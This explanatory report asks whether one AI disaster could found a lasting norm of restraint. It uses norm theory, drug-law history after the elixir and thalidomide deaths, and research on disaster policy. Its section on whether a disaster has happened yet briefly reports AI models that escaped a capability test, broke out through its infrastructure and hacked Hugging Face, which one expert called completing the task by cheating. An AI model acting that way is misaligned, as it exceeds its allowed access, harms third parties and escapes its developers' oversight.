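# Can a Single AI Disaster Create a Lasting Norm of Restraint?

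## What the question means

A norm of restraint is a shared standard against building, using or spreading a technology that somebody could gain from. The best-known examples concern weapons. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nine now possess them, and many scholars attribute this at least partly to a belief that using one would be wrong. People who debate artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether a similar norm could develop for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many suspect that it would take a disaster to create one.

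Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, gave a version of this view in a November 2026 interview. He expects an AI equivalent of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident within about a year, probably an attack on energy systems, and thinks it "may be enough to make people really pay attention" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*).

The question is whether governments and companies would still hold back from something profitable or militarily useful after the fear caused by an AI disaster had gone. Getting their attention is easier, but a government can focus on the disaster for a month and then stop, or pass a law in that month that few people mind breaking ten years later. Answering the question therefore requires a fairly exact definition of "norm."

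### Norms and their lookalikes

Political scientists mostly agree that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, the definition given in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). "Identity" here means a kind of actor, such as a doctor, an army or a state. Norms differ from other rules in having a quality that Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness", meaning that people who share a norm approve or disapprove of others depending on whether they follow it.

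Nobody can observe an "ought" directly, but we can infer it from how actors respond when a norm is broken. Others disapprove, and those who broke the norm usually feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which took trouble to justify keeping land mines in South Korea in the 1990s. It would have had no need to justify them without an emerging norm against mines.

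A parliament can amend a law by a vote, but no comparable procedure exists for changing a norm, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) takes from the philosopher Ryan Muldoon. Laws and norms can also exist without each other. Plenty of drivers break speed limits without shame, and the nuclear taboo took hold without a treaty that explicitly banned using the bomb.

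Habits are easier to distinguish from norms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect others to. So by itself, a long record of not doing something is weak evidence of a norm. Nina Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons, treating the taboo as the belief about non-use rather than non-use itself.

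Restraint that merely serves an actor's interests is easy to mistake for a norm. A company might delay a model because it fears lawsuits, or because the model isn't very good, and then describe the delay as responsibility. In Tannenwald's account, realists, the international relations scholars who explain what states do by power and interest, tend to see the taboo against using nuclear weapons as hardly distinguishable from prudence. Their suspicion is reasonable, but restraint that serves an interest can also be a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink note that keeping a norm is often in an actor's interest because reputation is valuable. To tell a norm from mere self-interest, one has to find a case where restraint went against the actor's interests and see what the actor did.

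A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden act, and breaking it brings stigma. Tannenwald adds that taboos concern danger, and that the nuclear taboo has a clear threshold, which any use crosses, however small the weapon. A norm of restraint on AI could fall well short of a taboo and still count, but it would have to keep laboratories from building a dangerous system. Rules that only make them build it carefully, such as inspection requirements, are regulation.

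### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

During emergence, a few committed people, known as norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a generally accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, and the experience led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The campaign led to the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and usually need a few governments to take up the cause. They also have to displace older ideas. Dunant's colleagues, for example, had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war.

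If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other states then adopt it quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want other states to regard them as respectable and their leaders want to think well of themselves. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did in the next twenty years.

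Internalisation is the last stage of the process. People stop arguing about the norm and follow it almost automatically; few now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Professional training helps norms reach this stage by teaching each new generation of doctors or officers what people in their profession do not do. Many norms never get there, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that completing the cycle is not inevitable.

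They also offer a rule of thumb, that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm. Suffrage fits, and so does the campaign against land mines, which had the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 by that December. But they call the hypothesis tentative and admit that scholars had no theory of why norms tip or when to expect it. They also call some states "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Only a handful of companies in very few countries can build frontier AI. That qualification therefore probably matters more for AI than the one-third rule, since a hundred governments with no such companies could renounce the technology and change little.

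Finnemore and Sikkink argue that shocks such as wars and depressions can discredit the ideas people blame for them and set off a search for new ones. A shock can therefore help a norm emerge, but lasting restraint comes at the end of the cycle, after a long stretch of campaigning, imitation and training. Dunant's battle gave him his cause, but people still had to write the convention and teach it to soldiers. Anyone who thinks that one AI disaster would create a lasting norm therefore needs to explain how that middle stretch would happen, or give a reason to think that a disaster could shorten it. Finnemore and Sikkink do suspect that the cycle has sped up, citing the norm on violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years.

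### Disasters, warning shots and near misses

Public policy scholars call this kind of shock a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland prefers the term *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 doesn't fit the definition, despite its many deaths, because it came on slowly and experts had expected something like it.

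A warning shot is an event that people take as evidence of worse to come. In July 2026, AI models made by OpenAI escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called this a warning shot.

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but did little harm. *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald, 2022) mentions repeated Cold War close calls caused by human or computer error, none of which led to a nuclear explosion in war.

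An event can be both a "near miss" and a "warning shot", because the first term describes how much harm it did and the second describes how people interpreted it. A near miss that officials keep secret is neither a warning shot to the public nor a focusing event, though the few who know about it may learn from it.

### Four tests of durability

Restraint is durable if it outlasts public attention and holds when breaking it would pay. Four tests make that definition usable on historical cases.

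The restraint has to outlast attention to the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues observe that the time for changing policy after a disaster is short, lasting roughly as long as the public and the media are occupied with the event and the recovery. Governments act under pressure during that period, so the evidence that counts is whether the restraint still holds later, preferably decades later, when a minister could drop it with little press coverage.

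A lasting norm of restraint has to hold when an actor has the means to break it, a real reason to do so, and no certainty of punishment. Years in which nobody wanted to break the norm are not evidence that it holds. In a 2010 interview for SGI Quarterly, *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald argued that the taboo helps explain why states did not use nuclear weapons even where deterrence, the fear of nuclear reprisal, was not operating. Historians can dispute these cases, but they are the right kind to look for.

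When somebody breaks the norm, others have to condemn the breach, or the violator has to deny or excuse it. A violation does not by itself show that a norm has failed. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that compliance is not the best measure of whether a norm is under challenge. People break the norm against lying every day, but they still hide their lies. MacDonald lists military action, economic sanctions, condemnation by other leaders and censure at the United Nations as possible responses to a breach of the nuclear taboo. It is a bad sign when a violator announces the breach openly and nobody objects.

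Finally, the restraint has to bind rivals too. It need not bind everyone, since the United States stayed out of the land mine treaty and the norm spread anyway. But if the actors who stay out are the ones with the most to gain, those who join will feel more disadvantaged by their restraint each year. By MacDonald's count, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 86 signatories by March 2022, none of which possessed nuclear weapons.

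A law can last and still fall far short of a norm of restraint. Suppose an AI system brings down a country's power grid for a week, and the country's parliament responds by banning companies from training models above a certain size. Fifteen years later the law is still in force, so it has outlasted attention to the disaster. But the government has granted an exemption each time a foreign competitor pulled ahead. Two companies have trained larger models without an exemption, said so in their advertising, paid a small fine and lost no customers. Companies abroad never faced such a limit. The law passes one test and fails three, but a historian who asked only whether the disaster had led to lasting legislation would count it as a success.

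### Whether an AI disaster has happened yet

In this report, an AI disaster is a sudden event with large, visible harm that the public and officials blame on an AI system. This excludes gradual harms such as job losses, however serious, and failures that only specialists notice. The definition includes blame because blame is what motivates people to act. If an AI system caused a blackout but everyone blamed a storm, no norm about AI would follow. Attribution, which means establishing what or who caused an event and getting others to accept it, is therefore part of what makes an event an AI disaster. An attack in which a person used an AI system as a weapon could qualify, but only if the system got much of the blame.

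The Hugging Face incident is the most obvious candidate up to December 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, so attribution was quick and came from the developer itself. But the incident lacked the harm of a disaster. Booth describes a serious breach with limited immediate consequences, and adds that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

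People disagreed about what the facts meant even after they were admitted. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the agent had done what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. A larger event would probably start the same argument, and each side would have more money and lawyers.

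Attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 are another candidate. The security company CrowdStrike reported on 7 October that the attackers had used several AI tools, including large language models. On that account, the attacks were a human crime committed with the help of AI. Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) treats them as an example of AI-assisted crime, and the disaster in its headline as still to come.

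That headline is based on a report by the news site Axios that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for the public revolt that might follow a catastrophe. Unnamed insiders thought a catastrophe could come within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it does not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable. Because the forecasts are anonymous, they tell us little about whether a disaster will happen in that time, but they are decent evidence that people in the industry do not think one has happened already. Hinton evidently doesn't either. In Landymore's account, he cited the year's break-ins by AI agents as a cause for concern but still spoke of the AI Chernobyl as a future event. By the definition above, no event up to early December 2026 qualifies.

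Nobody can yet observe how an AI disaster affects norms, so people argue from other technologies and from smaller AI failures. Some hold that a disaster can create a lasting norm, because a shared shock can change what people consider acceptable. Others hold that the reaction fades, and that governments and companies resume their earlier behavior once news coverage declines and the disadvantages of restraint become clear. A third view is that a disaster creates a lasting norm only where a proposal has already been drafted and politicians are already inclined to adopt it. Still others think it is a mistake to wait for a disaster, since the first one may come too late to learn from or may frighten governments into bad rules.

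## The view that a disaster can found a lasting norm

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments either to help AI companies agree to stop or to impose controls on them. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the head of an AI company told Russell that they did not expect this "until there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive called that the best case, because the alternative was that governments would not step in at all. Russell has passed on the remark more than once, and in February 2026 he told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that nothing less than such a disaster would jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety.

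Competition probably explains why an executive would call a disaster the best case. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes Russell, who believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. A disaster might lead a government to make them all stop together. Some security experts thought a lesser accident might be enough. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that these experts were waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania reactor in 1979.

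Scholars of regulation commonly make a general version of this prediction, that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) cites Lawrence Rothenberg's summary of the idea, in which a dramatic event shows the public what can go wrong in an unregulated market, and the outcry pushes elected officials to make rules. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023), a survey of other technologies, adds that such rules matter to an industry for decades.

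But all of this is about regulation, and a lasting norm is a larger claim. The argument for it has four steps.

### From shock to standard

Before a disaster, the danger is only a forecast, which politicians can ignore. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that until recently people often dismissed misalignment, in which a model chooses actions its user does not want, as science fiction. A disaster can quickly change a reasonable person's mind. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists about AI are right. The chance of a major disaster in the next five years is 50% if the pessimists are right and 1% if the optimists are. If such a disaster happens, the minister should then think the pessimists are about 85% likely to be right.

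That result depends heavily on what the optimists had predicted. If they had put the chance of a disaster at 25%, the same event would raise the minister's confidence in the pessimists only to about 18%. So a disaster most damages the reputations of people who had ruled it out, some of whom will have been blocking rules. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accused the AI company Anthropic of using a strategy "based on fearmongering" to get regulation that suited it. He would find that accusation harder to make if an AI system had killed several hundred people.

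The third step is assigning blame. A disaster has identifiable victims and, usually, somebody who caused it. Both matter because a norm has to specify who ought not to do what, and "companies must not do what that company did" is easy to understand. This step can fail, as it did with the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, which AI Impacts lists in its survey. The pandemic killed millions of people, but nobody has settled where the virus came from, and the suspicion had led to no significant change in policy when the survey appeared.

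Finally, everyone sees the disaster and knows that everyone else has seen it. People who smell smoke in a crowded room may all stay in their seats because nobody else has moved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that a fire alarm works by creating "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". If Russell is right about the chief executives, they are in a similar position. A disaster would let somebody propose an agreement without looking foolish, though the temptation to cheat on it would remain.

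On the most plausible version of this view, the fear a disaster causes has to last only until a government has written a rule and given an office the job of enforcing it. The norm can then outlast the fear because officials, lawyers and scientists learn the rule as part of their training, which is how Finnemore and Sikkink think many norms become automatic. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the way the United States approves medicines.

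### The elixir and the Act of 1938

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with adulteration and labelling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a stronger law, but by its own account the bill had been stalled in Congress for five years.

That June, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely in tablets and powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody checked whether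 it was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the death toll at 71 adults and 34 children.

FDA inspectors recovered most of the 240 gallons, which they had the power to seize only because the product was misbranded. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law.

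This case shows all four steps. Deaths in 15 states had made the danger of untested drugs concrete, and newspapers and radio stations across the country had carried warnings. A mother wrote to President Roosevelt about how her daughter had died and asked him to stop such sales. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, gave the public someone to blame when he announced, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." The law had not required the company to test the drug for safety, which was a strong argument for changing it.

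Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. From then on, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and had to supply adequate directions for safe use. But an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act on it within 60 days, and a company did not have to show that the drug worked.

### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

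Thalidomide was a sedative from the German company Chemie Grünenthal. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug, notes that advertisements called it completely safe right up to its withdrawal in November 1961. By then a German paediatrician and an Australian obstetrician had independently linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, puts the number of birth defects above 10,000 worldwide. FDA historian John Swann, in an interview for the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, estimates 8,000 to 10,000, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

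The United States had about 17 cases. The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell the drug there, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, kept sending it back for better evidence. Meanwhile, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors in a supposed clinical trial, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices. In 1961 he introduced a bill, which the industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed and the White House did not support. News of the birth defects did not help him at first, because the few American press reports in early 1962 attracted little notice. In July his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and the drug to the *Washington Post*, which put it on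 the front page, and the rest of the press followed. Hooper and Henderson (2024) say in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that President Kennedy went in a few weeks from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

So it took deliberate effort to create the common knowledge in the fourth step. The facts had been public in Germany for eight months before a senator with a stalled bill made sure that Americans heard about them. He acted as what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur, using a disaster that had happened almost entirely in other countries.

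The amendments required companies to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, as well as showing that it was safe. They also abolished automatic approval, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. Researchers had to obtain informed consent from the people they tested drugs on, and the FDA gained closer control over trials, factories and prescription drug advertising.

### How far the rule still binds in 2026

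Companies still have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they can market it. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance issued in June, quotes the requirement of substantial evidence as current law. People now argue about how much evidence counts as substantial.

For decades the FDA usually wanted two trials before approving a drug. A worthless drug has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial at the usual statistical threshold, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000. Dropping the second trial therefore makes approving a worthless drug about forty times as likely, unless other evidence makes up the difference. Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on related drugs. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes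 in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 approvals have most often rested on one study.

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior colleague announced that a single trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that scientists now understand how drugs act in the body well enough to make the second trial unnecessary in most cases. The June draft takes the same direction but is not yet in force. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the draft does not purport to change the legal standard, only how the FDA will interpret it.

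Some of this does erode the norm, but Prasad and Makary deny that they are relaxing standards and suggest that closer attention to one good trial might even raise them. People who share a norm justify themselves in its terms even while they loosen it. Officials who no longer believed in proof before sale would have no reason to argue this way.

The rule also has exceptions. Hooper and Henderson note that about 160 million Americans had received a COVID-19 vaccine under an emergency exception before the FDA formally approved one. The manufacturers had run large trials first, so this was more a shortcut within the rule than a breach of it. Still, it suggests that governments will relax even an old and popular rule when waiting becomes too harmful. The norm mainly restrains sellers, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unproven use, and more than one in five outpatient prescriptions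 in the United States are of this kind.

### How good the example is

The obvious objection is that the FDA and a proposed bill already existed before each disaster. The proposals plainly mattered in these cases, though whether a disaster can have any effect without a ready proposal is a separate dispute.

Defenders of this view reply that neither bill would have passed in the same form without the deaths. Before the summer of 1962, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, Congress had seemed ready to block drug reform. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, adds that the version Congress passed had lost most of Kefauver's provisions on price competition and emphasized safety and efficacy. The 1938 case is stronger still, because the disaster changed the law's content as well as its timing. Ballentine describes the section on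 new drugs as an addition made to prevent another such tragedy.

Even people who wish the law had never passed accept much of this. Hooper and Henderson think the 1962 amendments have caused more deaths than thalidomide did, and they still call the modern FDA "the house that thalidomide built". The reply is reasonable, but it shows only that these laws would not have passed when and as they did without the disasters. By 1937 Congress had settled most of the arguments over the earlier bill, and some drug law would probably have followed within a few years anyway.

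Hooper and Henderson's better objection is that the law did not fit the disaster. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative but was unsafe, and the FDA already had the power to refuse unsafe drugs. The main change in 1962 was the requirement to prove that drugs work. The new controls on trials did address how most of the American victims had received the drug. Still, Kefauver wanted proof of efficacy before he had heard of thalidomide, and the disaster helped him get it. An AI disaster could likewise produce a durable rule about something other than what went wrong.

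The rule has also had a serious drawback. Tantibanchachai reports that new drug approvals fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 in the following decade, although some of the missing drugs were presumably useless. Keeping the rule for six decades despite that decline may show real commitment. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) gives the less flattering explanation that lawmakers panicked in 1938 and 1962 and institutions then grew up around the results. Both explanations are probably partly right, and inertia is one way a norm outlasts the fear that produced it.

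The thalidomide application tested the 1938 rule. Twenty-three years had passed since the elixir, and thalidomide was selling almost as well as aspirin abroad. Merrell complained to Kelsey's superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but according to the FDA historian, her colleagues supported her. Hooper and Henderson claim that she had lost part of the application and was stalling to hide it. They rely on the recollection of someone who worked with her after she left the agency, which is weak evidence. In either account, a rule that Congress made after one disaster kept a profitable drug off the market long after the public had lost interest.

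Merrell, however, faced a government that could seize its stock. Honest drug companies also gain from the rule, because approval helps doctors tell their products from worthless ones. These companies also have reason to fear lawsuits if a drug does harm. An AI company that held back a powerful model might lose its customers to a competitor, which is the problem Russell's executives describe.

The United States also didn't have to worry much about rivals. Its law applies to any company, foreign or domestic, that sells drugs in the US market, and a country that let its companies sell untested medicines would gain no military advantage. *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* notes that other countries passed similar laws after thalidomide. They did so to protect their own patients, and would have had good reason to even if no other country had. A government deciding whether to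 restrain frontier AI, however, would have to consider what its rivals were building.

A rule that applies at sale might also come too late for AI. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, and Wallich told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover what companies do with models internally. Drug law had a similar gap between 1938 and 1962, when companies could freely hand out unapproved drugs for what they called research. About ten of the 17 American thalidomide cases came from Merrell's supposed trial, and Congress closed the gap only after that second disaster.

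## The view that the reaction fades

Most disasters do not lead to anything like the American drug laws that followed thalidomide. People who think the reaction to an AI disaster would fade can accept that history and still regard it as an exception. They expect some months of alarm, a few hearings and perhaps a law, after which companies would resume building what they were building before.

The usual starting point for this view is *Up and Down with Ecology*, in which the economist Anthony Downs (1972) asked how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. It had become a leading public concern much faster than its actual condition had changed. Downs thought that concern about most domestic problems rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle", which depends less on how bad the problem is than on how the public and the media become interested and then bored.

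### Downs's cycle

At first a problem alarms some experts, but the public isn't paying attention. Then a dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, makes people suddenly aware of it. Downs noticed that the public's alarm comes with a good deal of optimism, because voters press politicians to say they can solve the problem soon.

In the third stage people gradually learn that a solution would take sacrifice as well as money. Many problems come from arrangements that benefit a great many people, so solving them means taking away some of those benefits. Downs's example is smog, much of which came from cars that millions of Americans wanted to keep driving. Sometimes a new technology removes the harm without that sacrifice, but Downs thought Americans expected this far more often than it happened.

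Interest then declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, some get bored, and most feel a mixture of these. By this time a different problem is usually in the news. The old one ends up in what Downs calls a "twilight realm", where it gets occasional bursts of attention.

The reaction to an AI disaster might fade in this way. Suppose an AI system blacks out a region for a week and the government halts the training of larger models. In the first month, the halt seems to do almost no harm. A year later, hospitals that were expecting a better diagnostic system do not have one, pension funds have lost money on AI shares, and the army has a report on what a rival country is training. By then, the people who lost power have had it back for almost a year, while each of these groups has a specific complaint about the halt.

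Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to harm a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and to arise from something that benefits a majority or a powerful few. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. My imaginary blackout would meet the first two conditions fairly well, but I doubt it would meet the third.

AI companies release new models every few months, and the models keep behaving strangely, so newspapers could stay interested in AI for much longer than they did in smog.

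Downs based the cycle on his impressions and did not measure it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In welfare policy they counted 7 such changes in the 1950s (0.7 a year), 35 in the 1960s (3.5 a year) and 25 from 1970 to mid-1982 (2 a year). The yearly rate fell by more than two-fifths from its peak but stayed nearly three times as high as in the 1950s. Across the fields they could compare, they put activity after the peak decade 66% above its earlier level. Transport fits less well than they suggest. It had 20 changes in the 1950s, 37 in the 1960s and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982, so its yearly rate ended slightly below its 1950s level.

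Downs wrote that the agencies and programmes a government creates while people care almost always persist, and often have some effect. His cycle therefore suggests that an AI disaster would probably leave behind an office with a budget, even after public attention faded. It is harder to say whether that office could make a company hold back. The best evidence comes from what American officials did after Congress had passed its disaster laws.

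### What officials learned from disasters

Thomas Birkland, whose definition of a focusing event most of this research uses, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that they lead to different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez spill did highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. Less came of the accident at Three Mile Island, because its effects were intangible and people were already sharply divided over nuclear power. An AI failure could easily resemble Three Mile Island in both respects. Password theft, for example, does no visible damage, and people who fear frontier AI have been arguing for several years with people who call this fearmongering.

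Attention to a hazard also depends on whether anyone keeps working on it between disasters. For *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland counted stories in the *New York Times* from January 1990 to October 2002. Of the 376 about hurricanes, 363 appeared when there was a storm to report. Of the 345 about earthquakes, 210 were not prompted by a particular earthquake, and many of these discussed the chance of a bigger one or the risk to places such as nuclear power plants. The difference is probably due in part to a 1977 law that set up a federal earthquake research programme, since scientists with grants produce findings for reporters to write about.

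Neither field had a popular movement behind it. Birkland uses the political scientist Peter May's phrase "policy without publics" for this situation, in which professionals care about a danger and hardly anyone else does. People can't campaign against a hurricane, but environmental groups can campaign against an oil company and could presumably do the same to an AI company.

Birkland treats attention, policy change, and learning as separate outcomes. Reiners (2007) explains in *Review of Lessons of Disaster* that officials learn in this sense only when they design a better policy by deliberately using new information that a disaster revealed.

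American policy on natural disasters received plenty of attention and many new laws. Experts wanted mitigation, which means reducing the damage beforehand, for example through building codes or by keeping houses off floodplains. Congress gave mitigation a larger place in the law in 1988 and strengthened it in 1993 and 2000. A 2005 study that Birkland cites estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation brings four dollars in benefits. Yet between 1988 and mid-1996, spending under the main mitigation programme came to less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief, so mitigation had become law without becoming a norm. Birkland concludes that officials had not changed their behaviour, because quick relief after a flood benefits a politician more than preventing the damage would have.

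One programme, Project Impact, did seem to be working. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started it in 1997 to help towns and local businesses prepare for disasters together. When an earthquake struck near Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the project with keeping the damage small. The Bush administration ended it that same year, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress tried but failed to restore its $25 million in funding. Birkland argues that it was easy to end because FEMA's director had created it without a mandate from Congress and few local people fought for it. After the attacks of September 11, hardly anyone in Washington wanted to discuss a replacement.

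The FDA, by contrast, had a statute behind it, and established drug companies had something to gain from its approval. If a president or chief executive set up an AI safety programme after a disaster without either of these supports, it could disappear as quickly as Project Impact did.

September 11 shows that a reaction can last without much learning. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland (2009) argues that the attacks revealed little wrong with American emergency management, which had coped reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into a new Department of Homeland Security, where work on terrorism displaced work on floods and storms. Birkland thinks this badly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, though he allows that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 might have overwhelmed any agency.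 In an article for The Society Pages, he notes that the government launched the department two days before it established the commission to investigate the attacks.

That article sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns, only one of which counts as learning. His example is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely. More often, he thinks, officials change policy before anyone has investigated, publish a report that protects them, or ignore what the investigators recommend. Sometimes a careful investigation leads to no change. He calls the emptier reports "fantasy learning documents" because their purpose is mainly rhetorical.

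Birkland's findings are stronger evidence that rules made after an AI disaster would be unwise than that they would be short-lived. The Department of Homeland Security still exists more than two decades after the panic of 2001, and the 1962 drug amendments have lasted even though they were poorly suited to the problem with thalidomide.

### Natural disasters in 85 countries

Case studies can't show how often disasters change policy, because scholars tend to pick dramatic cases. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries. Under a 2005 United Nations agreement, the Hyogo Framework for Action, governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers subtracted each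 country's average for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015, so a country that rose from 3.0 to 3.5 had a policy change of 0.5.

They then compared these changes with the natural hazards each country suffered in 2007–2011, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. Because a flood that would be extreme in Canada may be ordinary in Bangladesh, they divided each figure by the country's own long-term average. If disasters lead to reform, countries that had an unusually bad few years should have improved their policies more than others.

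The relationship between disaster losses and policy change was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after allowing for income, type of hazard and starting score. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times their usual level, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but it reported no change in policy. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times their usual level, and it reported a gain of 0.85, the second largest of all. A disaster may well have contributed to reform in Chile, but its size does not explain why Chile acted and Japan did not.

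The study by Nohrstedt and colleagues is the best broad evidence that disasters change less than people expect, but it has several weaknesses. Officials graded their own governments. Most scores moved very little, with average changes between 0.12 and 0.26 in the four income groups, so any effect would be hard to detect. Some countries may have had less room to improve because they began with good policies, although the researchers checked for this and found no sign that it mattered. The database also includes any event that killed ten people or affected a hundred, and few of those would qualify as focusing events.

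A comparison between countries also misses any effect that crosses borders. Thalidomide did most of its harm in Europe, but it led to a large legal reform in the United States, which had only about 17 cases. Researchers comparing the two might have concluded that the birth defects hadn't caused the reform. News of an AI disaster would spread around the world within hours, so the country that suffered it might not be the one that reacted most.

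The most serious difficulty with applying this evidence to AI is that people make AI systems, unlike earthquakes. The 22 activities are ways of preparing for a danger, and none requires a company or an army to give up something it wants. This difference could make AI restraint either easier or harder than disaster policy. The public would have someone to blame for an AI disaster, which mattered a great deal in 1937. But those developing AI would also have money to oppose restraint, and no such lobby supports a mayor who neglects flood defences.

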